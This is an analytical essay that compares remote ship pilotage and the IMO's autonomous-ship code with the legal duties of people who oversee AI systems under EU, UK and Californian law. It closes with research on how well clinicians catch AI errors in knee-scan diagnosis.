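Pilots have nearly always worked from the ship's bridge. In remote pilotage, a licensed pilot with the same knowledge and duties as one on board guides the ship from a control room ashore. New international rules for autonomous ships allow even the master to work ashore.

### What a pilot gains by standing on the bridge

*Remote Pilotage* (Bouyssou Chen, 2026) reports that about two pilots a year die at work. On the insurers' estimate of 3.4 million piloted movements a year, that is one death for every 1.7 million movements. Staying ashore removes the risk of falling from a ladder, so boarding is only worthwhile if the pilot can do something on the bridge that can't be done from a shore station.

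One advantage of having the pilot on board is that he or she can look out of the window. On the Rosco Poplar, a red navigation light alerted the pilot when the GPS position was false. A pilot ashore who relied on the ship's broadcast position would have been as wrong as the traffic service, unless a camera on the ship could show the colour of a distant light at night.

The Cosco Busan is a counterexample. In the fog, an operator ashore could see that the ship was off its track when the pilot could not. But the operator mistook the ship's course over the ground for its heading, which the people on the bridge knew better. A ship is probably safest when someone ashore and someone aboard are both watching and the two use different instruments.

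A pilot on the bridge can also feel the ship vibrate, heel and turn. When Bouyssou Chen asked ten accident investigators from eight countries about remote pilotage, one objected that the pilot would have less sensory information. An automation expert from the mining industry replied that smell is the only sense machines cannot yet replace. Even if sensors can transmit everything else, a pilot may not notice a slow swing as quickly on a screen. An unresponsive operator is also less dangerous in mining, because a remotely operated truck can stop automatically, whereas a large ship in a channel can't stop quickly and may drift once it does.

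Judging a crew is harder from a distance. A pilot on the bridge can see that the helmsman is exhausted, or that the master and mate are discussing a worry in another language. Lookouts can also call out directly to the pilot, and one of the investigators thought a remote pilot would lose this advantage. Cameras and microphones might preserve some of this information, but the pilot would have to know where to look.

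Working from shore may also change the pilot's authority. Bouyssou Chen asks whether a remote pilot could still give orders directly to the helmsman. If orders had to go through the master, each would take longer and there would be another chance to mishear it. The pilot would also be more like an adviser than someone who has the conduct of the ship.

A pilot ashore no longer shares the danger of a grounding, but this loss probably matters least because that danger is a weak incentive on a large ship.

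Some of a pilot's work could be easier ashore. *Recommendations for the Development of a Legal Framework for Remote Piloting* (Vojković, Milenković et al., 2026) cites a writer in a British pilots' magazine who argues that pilots protect the whole port and constantly adjust a passage to other ships' movements. A control room with a view of all the traffic might be a good place to do that. The Dali's pilot could have asked for the bridge to be closed just as quickly from shore.

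### Remote pilotage in law and on trial

Some countries have allowed limited forms of remote pilotage for years. A Portuguese decree of 2002 permits it when the weather makes boarding unsafe, if the master agrees. Pilots on the Gironde estuary in France do it by radar, but only in good weather. These opposite weather conditions are consistent because the alternative to remote pilotage is different in each case. If a pilot cannot board in a storm, advice from shore may be much better than no pilot at all. In calm weather a pilot could board, so the remote service has to be nearly as good as a pilot on the bridge.

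Finland has the most detailed law. It first provided for remote pilotage in 2019, and the current rules are in the Ministry of Transport and Communications Finland's *Pilotage Act* (2023). Only the national pilotage company can apply for a permit, which lasts up to five years. Remote pilotage must not endanger or impede other traffic or harm the environment. Each permit must specify the channels, the ships, and where remote pilotage starts and ends, and it may set weather and ice limits.

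The master may refuse remote pilotage, and refusing must not affect the ship's ability to get a pilot. This safeguard is useful because the master is best placed to know whether the crew can manage without a pilot aboard. It would be weaker if remote pilotage became much cheaper and owners pressed masters to accept it. Vojković and colleagues cite an estimate that remote pilotage could halve the cost of pilotage, and one of the investigators suspected that its supporters cared more about money than about pilots' safety.

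The law on remote pilotage came well before the service. In a 2022 test, the bulk carrier Viikki sent live data from the port of Kokkola to a remote pilotage centre in Turku, alongside ordinary pilotage. Such a test can show whether the data arrive, but not how a crew performs without a pilot on the bridge. The pilotage director of Finnpilot, the national pilotage company, called the test encouraging but said that remote pilotage was "still years ahead", according to ESL Shipping's *The first ship equipped to utilize future fairway services*. In August 2026 Fintraffic, Finland's traffic management company, still described Finnpilot's work as developing "future remote pilotage concepts".

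Denmark has gone further in practice. In May 2025 the pilotage company DanPilot began an eighteen-month programme that it calls the world's first commercial trial (Törmä, *The harder half of remote pilotage*, 2026). The Danish Emergency Management Agency approved the programme (Marine Link, *Denmark Launches Data-Driven Remote Pilotage*, 2025). Pilots in a control centre ashore guide selected ships through the Kattegat and the western Baltic without boarding them. DanPilot's chief executive said that the method makes pilots' work safer and reduces emissions and customers' costs (Ship Management International, *Denmark first to launch data-driven remote pilotage*).

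Those claims are plausible, but they came before the trial had produced any data, and none concerns the ship's safety. Even 500 passages without an accident would show only, by the rule of three, that the risk of an accident per passage was below about 1 in 167. The selected ships may also be easier to guide than most. Running a remote pilot alongside an ordinary one, as at Kokkola, could be more informative if the pilot ashore recorded each order before hearing the one given on board. Researchers could then count how often the two disagreed and who was right, without putting the ship at risk.

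People involved in remote pilotage disagree about whether the technology is ready. Novia University of Applied Sciences' *Remote Pilotage Places Higher Demands on the Pilot* (2026) reports that a Finnish project, which included Finnpilot and several equipment makers, found the technology ready but the work more demanding for the pilot. Vojković and colleagues agree that it is ready, pointing to tugs that operators have steered from shore, in one case from 150 kilometres away. The international pilots' association, IMPA, began its own study in November 2024. Bouyssou Chen reports that the technology submitted so far is not advanced enough for trials. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since equipment makers want to sell remote pilotage and pilots may fear for their jobs.

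The tugs are weak evidence because their owners had equipped them for remote control, whereas a pilot has to handle whatever ship arrives. Vojković and colleagues think a ship would need several high-resolution cameras, secure and preferably duplicated communication links, and a continuous feed of navigational data. Owners are most likely to pay for this on ships that visit the same port every week, but the officers on those ships often know the water well already. A ship with a foreign crew on its first visit most needs a pilot but is the least likely to have the equipment. Remote pilotage may therefore spread first among the ships where a pilot adds the least, and a good safety record on those ships would be little evidence that it is safe on others.

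### Who answers for advice from shore

*The Plot of the Pilot*, a 2010 article by Woonings on Australian law, describes a ship that follows a pilot's radioed directions into a compulsory port and damages the wharf. Australian statutes defined a pilot as someone with the conduct of a ship, and courts and lawyers generally assumed that this meant someone on board. If they were right, the master would be guilty of entering without a pilot, even if the advice was excellent. The pilot might also lose the legal protection that covers pilotage. Tasmania was an exception because its law protected a licensed pilot who gave negligent "advice with respect to the navigation of vessels", apparently wherever the pilot was.

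Finland avoids much of this uncertainty by defining remote pilotage as pilotage. The master remains responsible for steering when following the pilot's instructions, and the pilotage company is liable for at most €100,000 per occurrence. A Finnish shipowner would therefore pay for most of a serious accident, as it would with a pilot on board.

It is less clear who should pay when the connection between a pilot ashore and the ship fails. For example, a ship could run aground if the connection drops after the pilot orders a turn to starboard but before the order to stop turning. Vojković and colleagues suggest that the shipowner, the port authority and the technology provider might share the liability. Finnpilot's pilotage director has argued that the law should limit the pilot's responsibility for such failures. Such a limit seems fair to the pilot, but it could leave the shipowner paying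 for the failure of a network that someone else chose and maintained.

### What the MASS Code asks of the master

An autonomous ship may have no crew for a pilot to advise. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code has applied on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

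Under the MASS Code, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, including when software is navigating, and should have the means to intervene. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. Whoever takes over should first have enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship and the centre. The ship should never be controlled from two places at once, which should prevent the kind of conflicting orders that Canadian pilots complained about.

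Crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand what is happening and take control. They should be able to override the navigation system immediately, by a simple means that is independent of that system. Logs should go back at least 30 days and be detailed enough to reconstruct what both people and software did.

These requirements are sensible and resemble the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. But an independent override is useful only if the master knows when to use it. The Rosco Poplar's crew could have turned the ship at any time, but did not know they had to. The Code calls for independent means of detecting and confirming fires. Its navigation chapter has no equivalent for the ship's position, although its general rules on backup systems and the existing rules on ships' equipment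 still apply.

"Ample time" is also vague. The Code sets goals and leaves the country whose flag the ship flies to decide whether a design meets them. That is reasonable for a new technology, because how much time is enough depends on the ship and the water, but two countries could approve very different arrangements.

Thirty days of logs should be enough to investigate a promptly reported accident. That may be too short a record to find patterns, such as a master who overrides the system too late once every few months. Owners may keep logs for longer, but a regulator that wants to learn from near misses would probably have to require them to.

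### A pilot for a ship with nobody aboard

The MASS Code mentions pilots by name only in a definition. It classes them as "third parties", along with ports, traffic services and people in distress, because they deal with the ship without being involved in operating it. This classification is odd, since a pilot usually directs the ship's navigation. The Code has no rule on compulsory pilotage, but under it owners should identify the local rules that apply to the ship, so a port can presumably still require a pilot.

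Under the Code, the master should be aboard if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this would require the master of a crewless ship, perhaps hundreds of miles away, to board whenever a pilot did. The drafters probably did not intend this, because the Code also provides for people rescued from the sea to communicate with the remote operations centre, which they would hardly need to do if the master had to be aboard. But the text does not exempt rescued people or pilots.

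Putting a pilot aboard an empty ship would also be difficult in practice. On an ordinary ship, an officer checks the ladder before the pilot climbs it, and a helmsman carries out the pilot's orders. On an empty ship, someone would have to rig the ladder remotely or bring people to do it. The pilot would then either take over the controls, which would require a formal transfer from shore, or stand on the bridge giving orders by radio. The pilot could still see out of the window, but there would be no crew aboard who might notice a mistake.

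A pilot in the remote operations centre might do better, because the pilot and master could hold their briefing face to face and look at the same screens. But they would also rely on the same sensors, so a false position could mislead them both.

Alternatively, the port could let the ship's own operators do the piloting. Vojković and colleagues suggest a remote pilotage exemption certificate for operators who know the area, complete standard training and have a good safety record. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency already has a voluntary scheme for training remote operators, described in its *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025). The scheme is generic, however, and would not by itself test knowledge of a particular port.

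Vojković and colleagues argue that fully autonomous ships ought to be exempt from compulsory pilotage, on the assumption that their software will be able to do the pilot's job. That assumption needs testing. A port exempts a ferry's mate because the mate has shown that they know the channel. The port could test software in the same way, using its own channel, tides and traffic, and repeat the test after each major update. Exempting a ship merely because nobody is aboard would remove the pilot without checking whether the software has the knowledge to replace them.

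### Responsibility without the means to discharge it

A common worry about autonomous machines is a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for what the machine does. The MASS Code largely closes that gap for the operation of the ship by always requiring a master, though it does not settle who pays for an accident. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that the danger is more precisely a "capability gap", in which the master is responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means to act.

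The argument starts from the master's dependence on others. On an autonomous ship, sensors determine what the master can know, software may determine what the ship does next, a communications link carries the master's commands, and a company decides how many people are on duty. Any of these can leave the master unable to act but still responsible. A country could therefore approve a ship with a qualified master and still lack the effective control that the law of the sea requires.

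Leite Neves da Luz identifies four things to check: whether the master has good enough information to judge the system's reliability, enough time to use that information, and clear lines of authority among everyone involved, and whether records will show afterwards if the master could realistically have intervened. Without such records, an investigator might blame a master who could not have.

Masters on board are also sometimes responsible for a ship they cannot control. The Dali's master was responsible for a ship with no propulsion, and the master of any ship remains responsible while asleep. But a sleeping master has usually left a qualified officer on the bridge and can often get there within a minute or two, while a master ashore may be responsible for several ships at once.

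### Two alarms at once

Suppose one master ashore is responsible for six ships, and two of them raise alarms at the same moment. The first has lost its steering in a channel and will hit the bank in four minutes. The second is on course to collide with a fishing boat in five minutes. The master needs three minutes to understand and act on each situation.

The master could save either ship alone with at least a minute to spare. But handling one after the other takes six minutes, so the ship left for second will have an accident even if the master has perfect information and both overrides work. An inspector who checked each ship separately would find nothing wrong, because the master lacks the means to intervene only when both ships need help at once.

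Some more invented numbers show how often this might happen. If each ship raises one serious alarm a day at a random time, and each alarm takes 15 minutes to deal with, then with six ships about 1 alarm in 20 will arrive while the master is busy with another ship. That is about two overlaps a week. With twelve ships, there are about nine. Doubling the number of ships more than quadruples the overlaps because there are twice as many alarms, and each is slightly more than twice as likely to arrive while the master is busy.

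The true figure could be worse, because alarms often share a cause. A storm, a satellite failure or a faulty software update could affect all six ships at once. The MASS Code partly accounts for this by classing any abnormal condition that affects more than one ship as an alarm.

The Code allows one centre to operate several ships. Each ship may have only one master at a time, but the Code does not limit how many ships a master may have. Each ship should have its own document setting minimum staffing, and a centre with several ships should have an overall plan that every flag state concerned approves. Adding a second ship may require a new review of the centre's approval. Staff should be able to pass one ship's alarms to another workstation, and in an emergency "dedicated human operators, including the master", should be able to take control until the emergency is over. This last requirement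 is hard to meet if two ships with the same master have emergencies at once.

Bringing in a second master would help only if that person were already following the ship. The Code rightly calls for giving a new master enough time to understand the situation, but in this example there is no time for that. The ships could also enter a fallback state, a predefined safe condition such as stopping or anchoring. That might give the master another hour in open water, but it may not prevent the collision in a narrow channel.

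The most practical solution is to give each ship its own remote operator, who can act without waiting for the master. Both ships might then avoid an accident. But for those few minutes the operator would be keeping the second ship safe, and the master would be responsible for it in name only. That may be acceptable, since an officer of the watch does the same while a master sleeps, but regulators should then judge the arrangement by the operator's training, workload and authority as well as the master's.

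Leite Neves da Luz recommends using the period before the Code becomes binding to test situations such as competing alarms, lost connections and rushed overrides, instead of just counting voyages without accidents. Researchers could find out how many ships one master can handle by adding ships and simultaneous alarms in a simulator until the master responds too late. They would then set the limit well below that number, with a lower limit for narrow channels.

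## What laws require of people who oversee AI systems

Pilotage laws can require a ship to pay for a pilot, carry one or let one direct it. Laws on AI vary in much the same way. An organisation can satisfy some by having a person present somewhere in the process. Others impose a capability duty, which requires that someone be able to notice a problem and step in, or a decision duty, which requires that a person judge each case before anything takes effect. The best-known capability duties, in the European Union's AI Act, do not apply yet. Most duties in force today are decision duties.

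### The EU's postponed duties

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, the main articles on human oversight, but it lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some products if other EU law protects people equally well.

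Some systems may be exempt from these duties for much longer. If a company first sells a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 14 unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies update most AI products often, so the value of this exemption will depend on what regulators count as a significant change.

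A weaker duty, in force since February 2025, requires organisations that provide or use AI to attend to their staff's "AI literacy". After the July amendment, they must take measures to support it but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 14 applies to providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or put them on the market. Under the European Commission's official online text, *Article 14*, a high-risk system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, a modest requirement, since a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes the article as a capability standard, meaning that someone must be able to override the system, not merely be present.

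The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, compared with 30 days under the MASS Code for autonomous ships. "Support" could include enough time to do the job, but the article does not mention this or limit how many cases one person may oversee.

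A company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding someone to approve the system's output. The Commission confirmed in draft guidelines of May 2026 that putting a person in the process does not change whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

### Two people to confirm a match

The AI Act's strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people therefore have a duty to decide whether each match is correct.

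The second person helps most if the two are unlikely to make the same mistake, as with a pilot and crew. But the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the system's operator and both to work for the same organisation. An operator who has just seen the system report a match is poorly placed to judge the two faces afresh. It would be better to show the second person the images without the system's score or the first person's answer.

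The rule also does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These include many of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm. When police search recorded footage, Article 26 still forbids them to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. They usually also need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours. A judge who authorises a search provides some independent control, but does not check whether the system later identifies the right person.

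### Decisions that software may not take alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

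The word "solely" creates a loophole. If any human participation were enough, a bank could avoid Article 22's restrictions by having a clerk press "approve". European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines that the EU's data protection board endorsed in 2018. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

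Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop (a "gate" in their terms), a different role from the one in Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 14 could allow a system that acts unless someone objects within, say, 30 seconds. Such a system would be unlikely to satisfy Article 22, because most of its decisions would involve no human judgment.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a less obvious version of the loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer a loan.

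The ruling is based on what actually determines the outcome rather than on who formally makes the decision, which makes it harder to comply by employing a clerk whose role is ceremonial. However, as with the silent pilot, an investigator could tell a careful clerk from an idle one only by looking at cases where the score was wrong.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

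The British test is clearer than "solely", but the same Act gave organisations more freedom to automate decisions. They may now make most significant decisions without human involvement if they tell the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The test therefore often determines which safeguards a person gets rather than whether a human must make the decision.

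California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, most directly requires a human to make the decision. When a health insurer reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary, only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify the care. That person must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may still approve care. Restricting refusals more than approvals makes sense for protecting patients, since a wrongful refusal usually harms them more than a wrongful approval does.

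Even this duty could become ceremonial, because the law sets no minimum time for a review. The news outlet ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine claims. At that pace, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours in total, whereas at five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, or about 80 doctors working full-time for two months. An insurer thus has a strong financial reason for quick reviews, and a regulator could easily catch the worst cases by checking the insurer's own time records.

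### Who chooses the overseer and who checks

These laws mostly leave the choice of overseer to the organisation whose system the overseer is supposed to check.

| Law | Kind of duty | Who chooses, trains and pays the overseer | Who checks compliance | Who may have to pay for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Capability | Nobody yet, since the provider only designs for oversight | The provider, or an outside body for some biometric systems and products | The provider |
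| AI Act, Article 26 | Capability | The deployer | A national authority | The deployer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision, with exceptions | The organisation responsible for the decision | A data protection authority | That organisation |
| UK rules of 2025 | Decision, or safeguards instead | The organisation responsible for the decision | The data protection regulator | That organisation |
| California's law | Decision | The insurer | State insurance and health-plan regulators | The insurer |

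None of the laws requires anyone to measure how often the overseers catch errors. California requires insurers to periodically review the software's performance, but not the clinicians'. Under the AI Act, the outside assessment of a biometric system takes place before the system is sold, and so before any employer has assigned anyone to oversee it.

Without such a measurement, organisations tend to offer whatever documents they have. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart can show who has authority over whom, but as evidence of oversight it is about as informative as a pilot's licence and much less informative than the tests with deliberate errors that Langer and colleagues discuss.

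The pay arrangements also resemble those in Queensland, where pilotage companies paid the check pilots who assessed the companies' pilots. An employee who keeps overriding a profitable system may annoy the manager who decides on promotions. Someone other than that manager could at least choose a sample of the employee's past decisions and have a second person judge them again. The overseers themselves need not be independent everywhere, since an outsider might not know the work well enough.

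When an insurer in California refuses to cover care, the patient can often take the refusal to an independent medical review. If outside doctors reverse one insurer's refusals far more often than another's, the first insurer's clinicians are probably missing more errors, though patients who appeal may not be typical.

### When the overseer misses an error

Someone harmed by a high-risk AI system may find it difficult to prove who was at fault. To help, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved certain kinds of fault, a court could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. These faults included designing a system that people could not effectively oversee and failing to monitor a system according to its instructions.

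The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer reports that it has no successor. The withdrawal removed the most direct link between poor oversight and compensation. However, the proposal's preamble had excluded harm caused by a person whom an AI system had only advised, on the grounds that a claimant could trace that harm to a human act. A company could therefore have moved a claim back under the ordinary rules by having an employee act on the output. Washington State's old description of pilots as merely "advisory" shifted costs in a similar way.

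A revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It covers software and allows courts to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it provides compensation only for injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system may have a claim against the manufacturer, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system has to rely on data protection, discrimination or national liability law.

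Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that until late 2027 mostly contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real. A provider could promise to pay the client if the people behind its system fail, a promise it could afford only if those people are competent. The payment has to exceed the loss because the client can't always prove the failure. If the loss is €100,000 and the client can prove the failure half the time, the payment must be €200,000 for the client to break even on average.

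However, English courts will not enforce a sum out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human expertise as such an interest. Insurers also began excluding generative AI from some policies in January 2026, which reduces what providers can credibly promise. Even if such contracts work, they protect the client who signs them, not the patient or job applicant.

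Like a pilot, the overseer has little personal financial liability. The AI Act places its oversight duties on companies, and employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. But the overseer can still lose a job or a professional licence or, in an extreme case, go to prison.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. The operators misread the situation, and much of the public blame fell on them rather than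 the design.

In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. The National Transportation Safety Board cited the driver's inattention first, but it also blamed Uber for failing to supervise its drivers or guard against the complacency that automation produces.

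Vasquez, the driver, could have braked and so had some control, but the company had designed the job, which was to watch a car that usually drove itself. It seems fair to hold an overseer responsible for deliberately looking away, though not to treat that as the whole explanation when attention was likely to lapse. The case for blaming an overseer is much weaker when nobody could have intervened in time, and a ship's master who is ashore could also be unable to intervene.

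The compulsory pilot defence gave shipowners a financial reason to find witnesses against the pilot. A provider that sells an AI system to a hospital has a similar reason to argue that the hospital's doctor should have caught the system's error, since the hospital may then have to pay. Logs showing what the doctor saw, and for how long, would make this argument easier to test.

### Giving the person a defined job

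In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price warn against adding a human without designing the role. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that an algorithm lacks judgment, add a person who has it, and expect the strengths of both. But a system that combines a person and a machine has problems that neither has alone. For example, the person may trust the machine too much or have too little time to use their judgment.

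They also point out that people serve different purposes in such systems. Some correct errors or take over when the machine fails. Others slow a process down, explain its results, treat people with respect, or answer for what happens. These jobs need different conditions: someone who corrects errors needs information that does not come from the machine, while someone who explains a refusal needs time with the person refused. If a reviewer's purpose is to slow the process down, a manager who counts cases per hour will judge that reviewer a poor employee.

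Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to decide what the human overseer is for and then regulate the whole system, including workload, training and equipment. The AI Act does part of this. Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, authority and support. But deployers can organise the work as they like. Some freedom is unavoidable, because the same rules cover hospitals, banks and schools. A law could still require each deployer to write down which errors the overseer should catch, how long that takes, and how the deployer knows the oversight works.

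### Reasons for a person other than accuracy

Defenders of human involvement reply that catching errors is only one reason for it. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should have a legal right to challenge decisions that AI systems make about them. An applicant who has a named person to contact can ask for reasons, report errors in the file, and begin an appeal. Many people also think it is disrespectful to let a machine refuse someone a home or a treatment without a human considering their circumstances, even if the decision is right.

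Pilotage offers little guidance on this, because a shipowner wants the ship to arrive safely and presumably does not care whether the pilot understands the owner's circumstances. For a person seeking a loan or medical care, being heard can be part of a good outcome.

An appeal can also improve accuracy. In an invented example, an insurer's software wrongly refuses 100 claims and a hurried reviewer catches 5. If 20 of the other 95 patients appeal, and a doctor who reads their files reverses 15 refusals, the appeals correct three times as many errors as the first review. But appeals are a poor substitute for getting the first decision right, because 80 patients are still wrongly refused. Of these, 75 never appealed, and those who were too ill, busy or discouraged to do so may be among the people who most needed the treatment.

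These reasons do not justify a ceremonial overseer. An overseer who has not read the file cannot explain the decision, and one who lacks the authority to change it cannot offer a real appeal. Giving people the false impression that a human considered their case may even be worse than having no overseer.

Under the GDPR and the British rules, the specific rights to human intervention and to contest a decision apply to solely automated decisions, so an organisation that has a person review a decision before it is made may avoid having to offer a review afterwards. People lose relatively little if the first reviewer does the job well, but if the reviewer only appears to do it, they lose the appeal that might have exposed the error. It is therefore more important that courts and regulators apply "solely" and "meaningful" strictly.

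### What "control" leaves open

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His main concern was AI that could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four proposed guardrails, which Britain hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The first is that AI does what people want, and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

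That is a sensible capability to ask for, but the announcement does not specify who "we" are, what they need to know, how quickly they must be able to act, or who is liable if they fail. Another guardrail, that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, partly answers the question of who tests the oversight.

"Control" could also mean several things. A person might approve each action, watch and intervene, review the results later, or set limits in advance (distinctions drawn from Baum and Laux). Approving each action would be very slow for a system that takes thousands of steps an hour. Reviewing the results later is practical, but the harm may already have happened. Limits set in advance can work at any speed, as long as the system keeps to them and the people who set them foresaw the danger.

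Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards require only that someone at each company can stop its systems, a company could comply by giving an employee a stop button, even if that employee had no way to know when to press it.

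## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

An employee with a stop button can prevent harm only if they notice that something has gone wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubted that people can do this reliably. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions taken "solely" by software, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cited evidence that the person would catch mistakes.

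Most of the evidence Green found suggested that people do not reliably catch the errors of AI systems. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were right three times as often as they were. When judges in several American jurisdictions overruled software that assessed defendants' risk, they frequently did so to detain people it had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

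Green thought ineffective oversight could itself do harm, by giving agencies an excuse to adopt a faulty system and a junior employee to blame when it failed. Green proposed requiring agencies to publish evidence that people can oversee a particular system, and to win public approval, before using it.

The survey mentions one exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of a tool that scored families' risk. They could probably do this because they also knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not reflect.

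Later research is more mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes do not, and that the reasons are often unclear. Most of the good experiments are in medicine, because researchers there can usually establish the right answer.

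### Knee scans

In one laboratory study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's help and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. With the AI's help, they made 290 wrong diagnoses. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI had given a wrong answer and the clinician was right without its help. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias, and Bauer cites them as an example of a problem that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act anticipates but cannot prevent.

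The percentage is high partly because the AI's help cut the clinicians' errors from about 1,020 to 290, which made the errors it caused a larger share of those left. If it had eliminated every other kind of error, the share would have been 100%, and the patients would have been even better off.

The study's breakdown of its 8,000 readings also shows how the AI would have done by itself:

| Who made the diagnosis | Wrong diagnoses |
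|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 12.8% |
| AI alone | 9.1% |
| Clinicians with AI | 3.6% |

The clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of the readings that the AI got wrong, and they rarely made an error when the AI was right. The AI alone would have made two and a half times as many errors, so their role was substantive. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy, the most demanding kind of effective oversight, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

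It worked here for several likely reasons. The clinicians could read the scans themselves, they had only one question to answer, and the display showed how confident the AI was. They also mostly made mistakes on different scans from the AI. Clinicians working alone were wrong on the same scan as the AI in 2.1% of readings, compared with the 1.2% (9.1% × 12.8%) expected if the two sets of errors had been independent. Some scans were evidently hard for both, but a second opinion was still useful.

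The clinicians were poor judges of their own vigilance. The researchers had warned them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low, but it misled them most in those cases. In interviews afterwards, all of those asked denied that it had misled them. An employer who asks overseers whether they check carefully will probably learn very little.

The researchers estimated that hiding the AI's answer on the 16 riskiest scans would reduce the misled diagnoses by 41.7%, but all errors by only 8.6%. They calculated this from the existing answers instead of running the test again. Hiding answers may also stop helping as AI improves. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation study, found that hiding answers helped when the person outperformed the AI, but that showing every answer was better when the AI outperformed the person.

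The study had no real patients and only one condition to diagnose, and some of the researchers worked for an AI company or shared a patent on the model. Although it is good evidence that oversight can work, it is weak evidence that oversight usually works.

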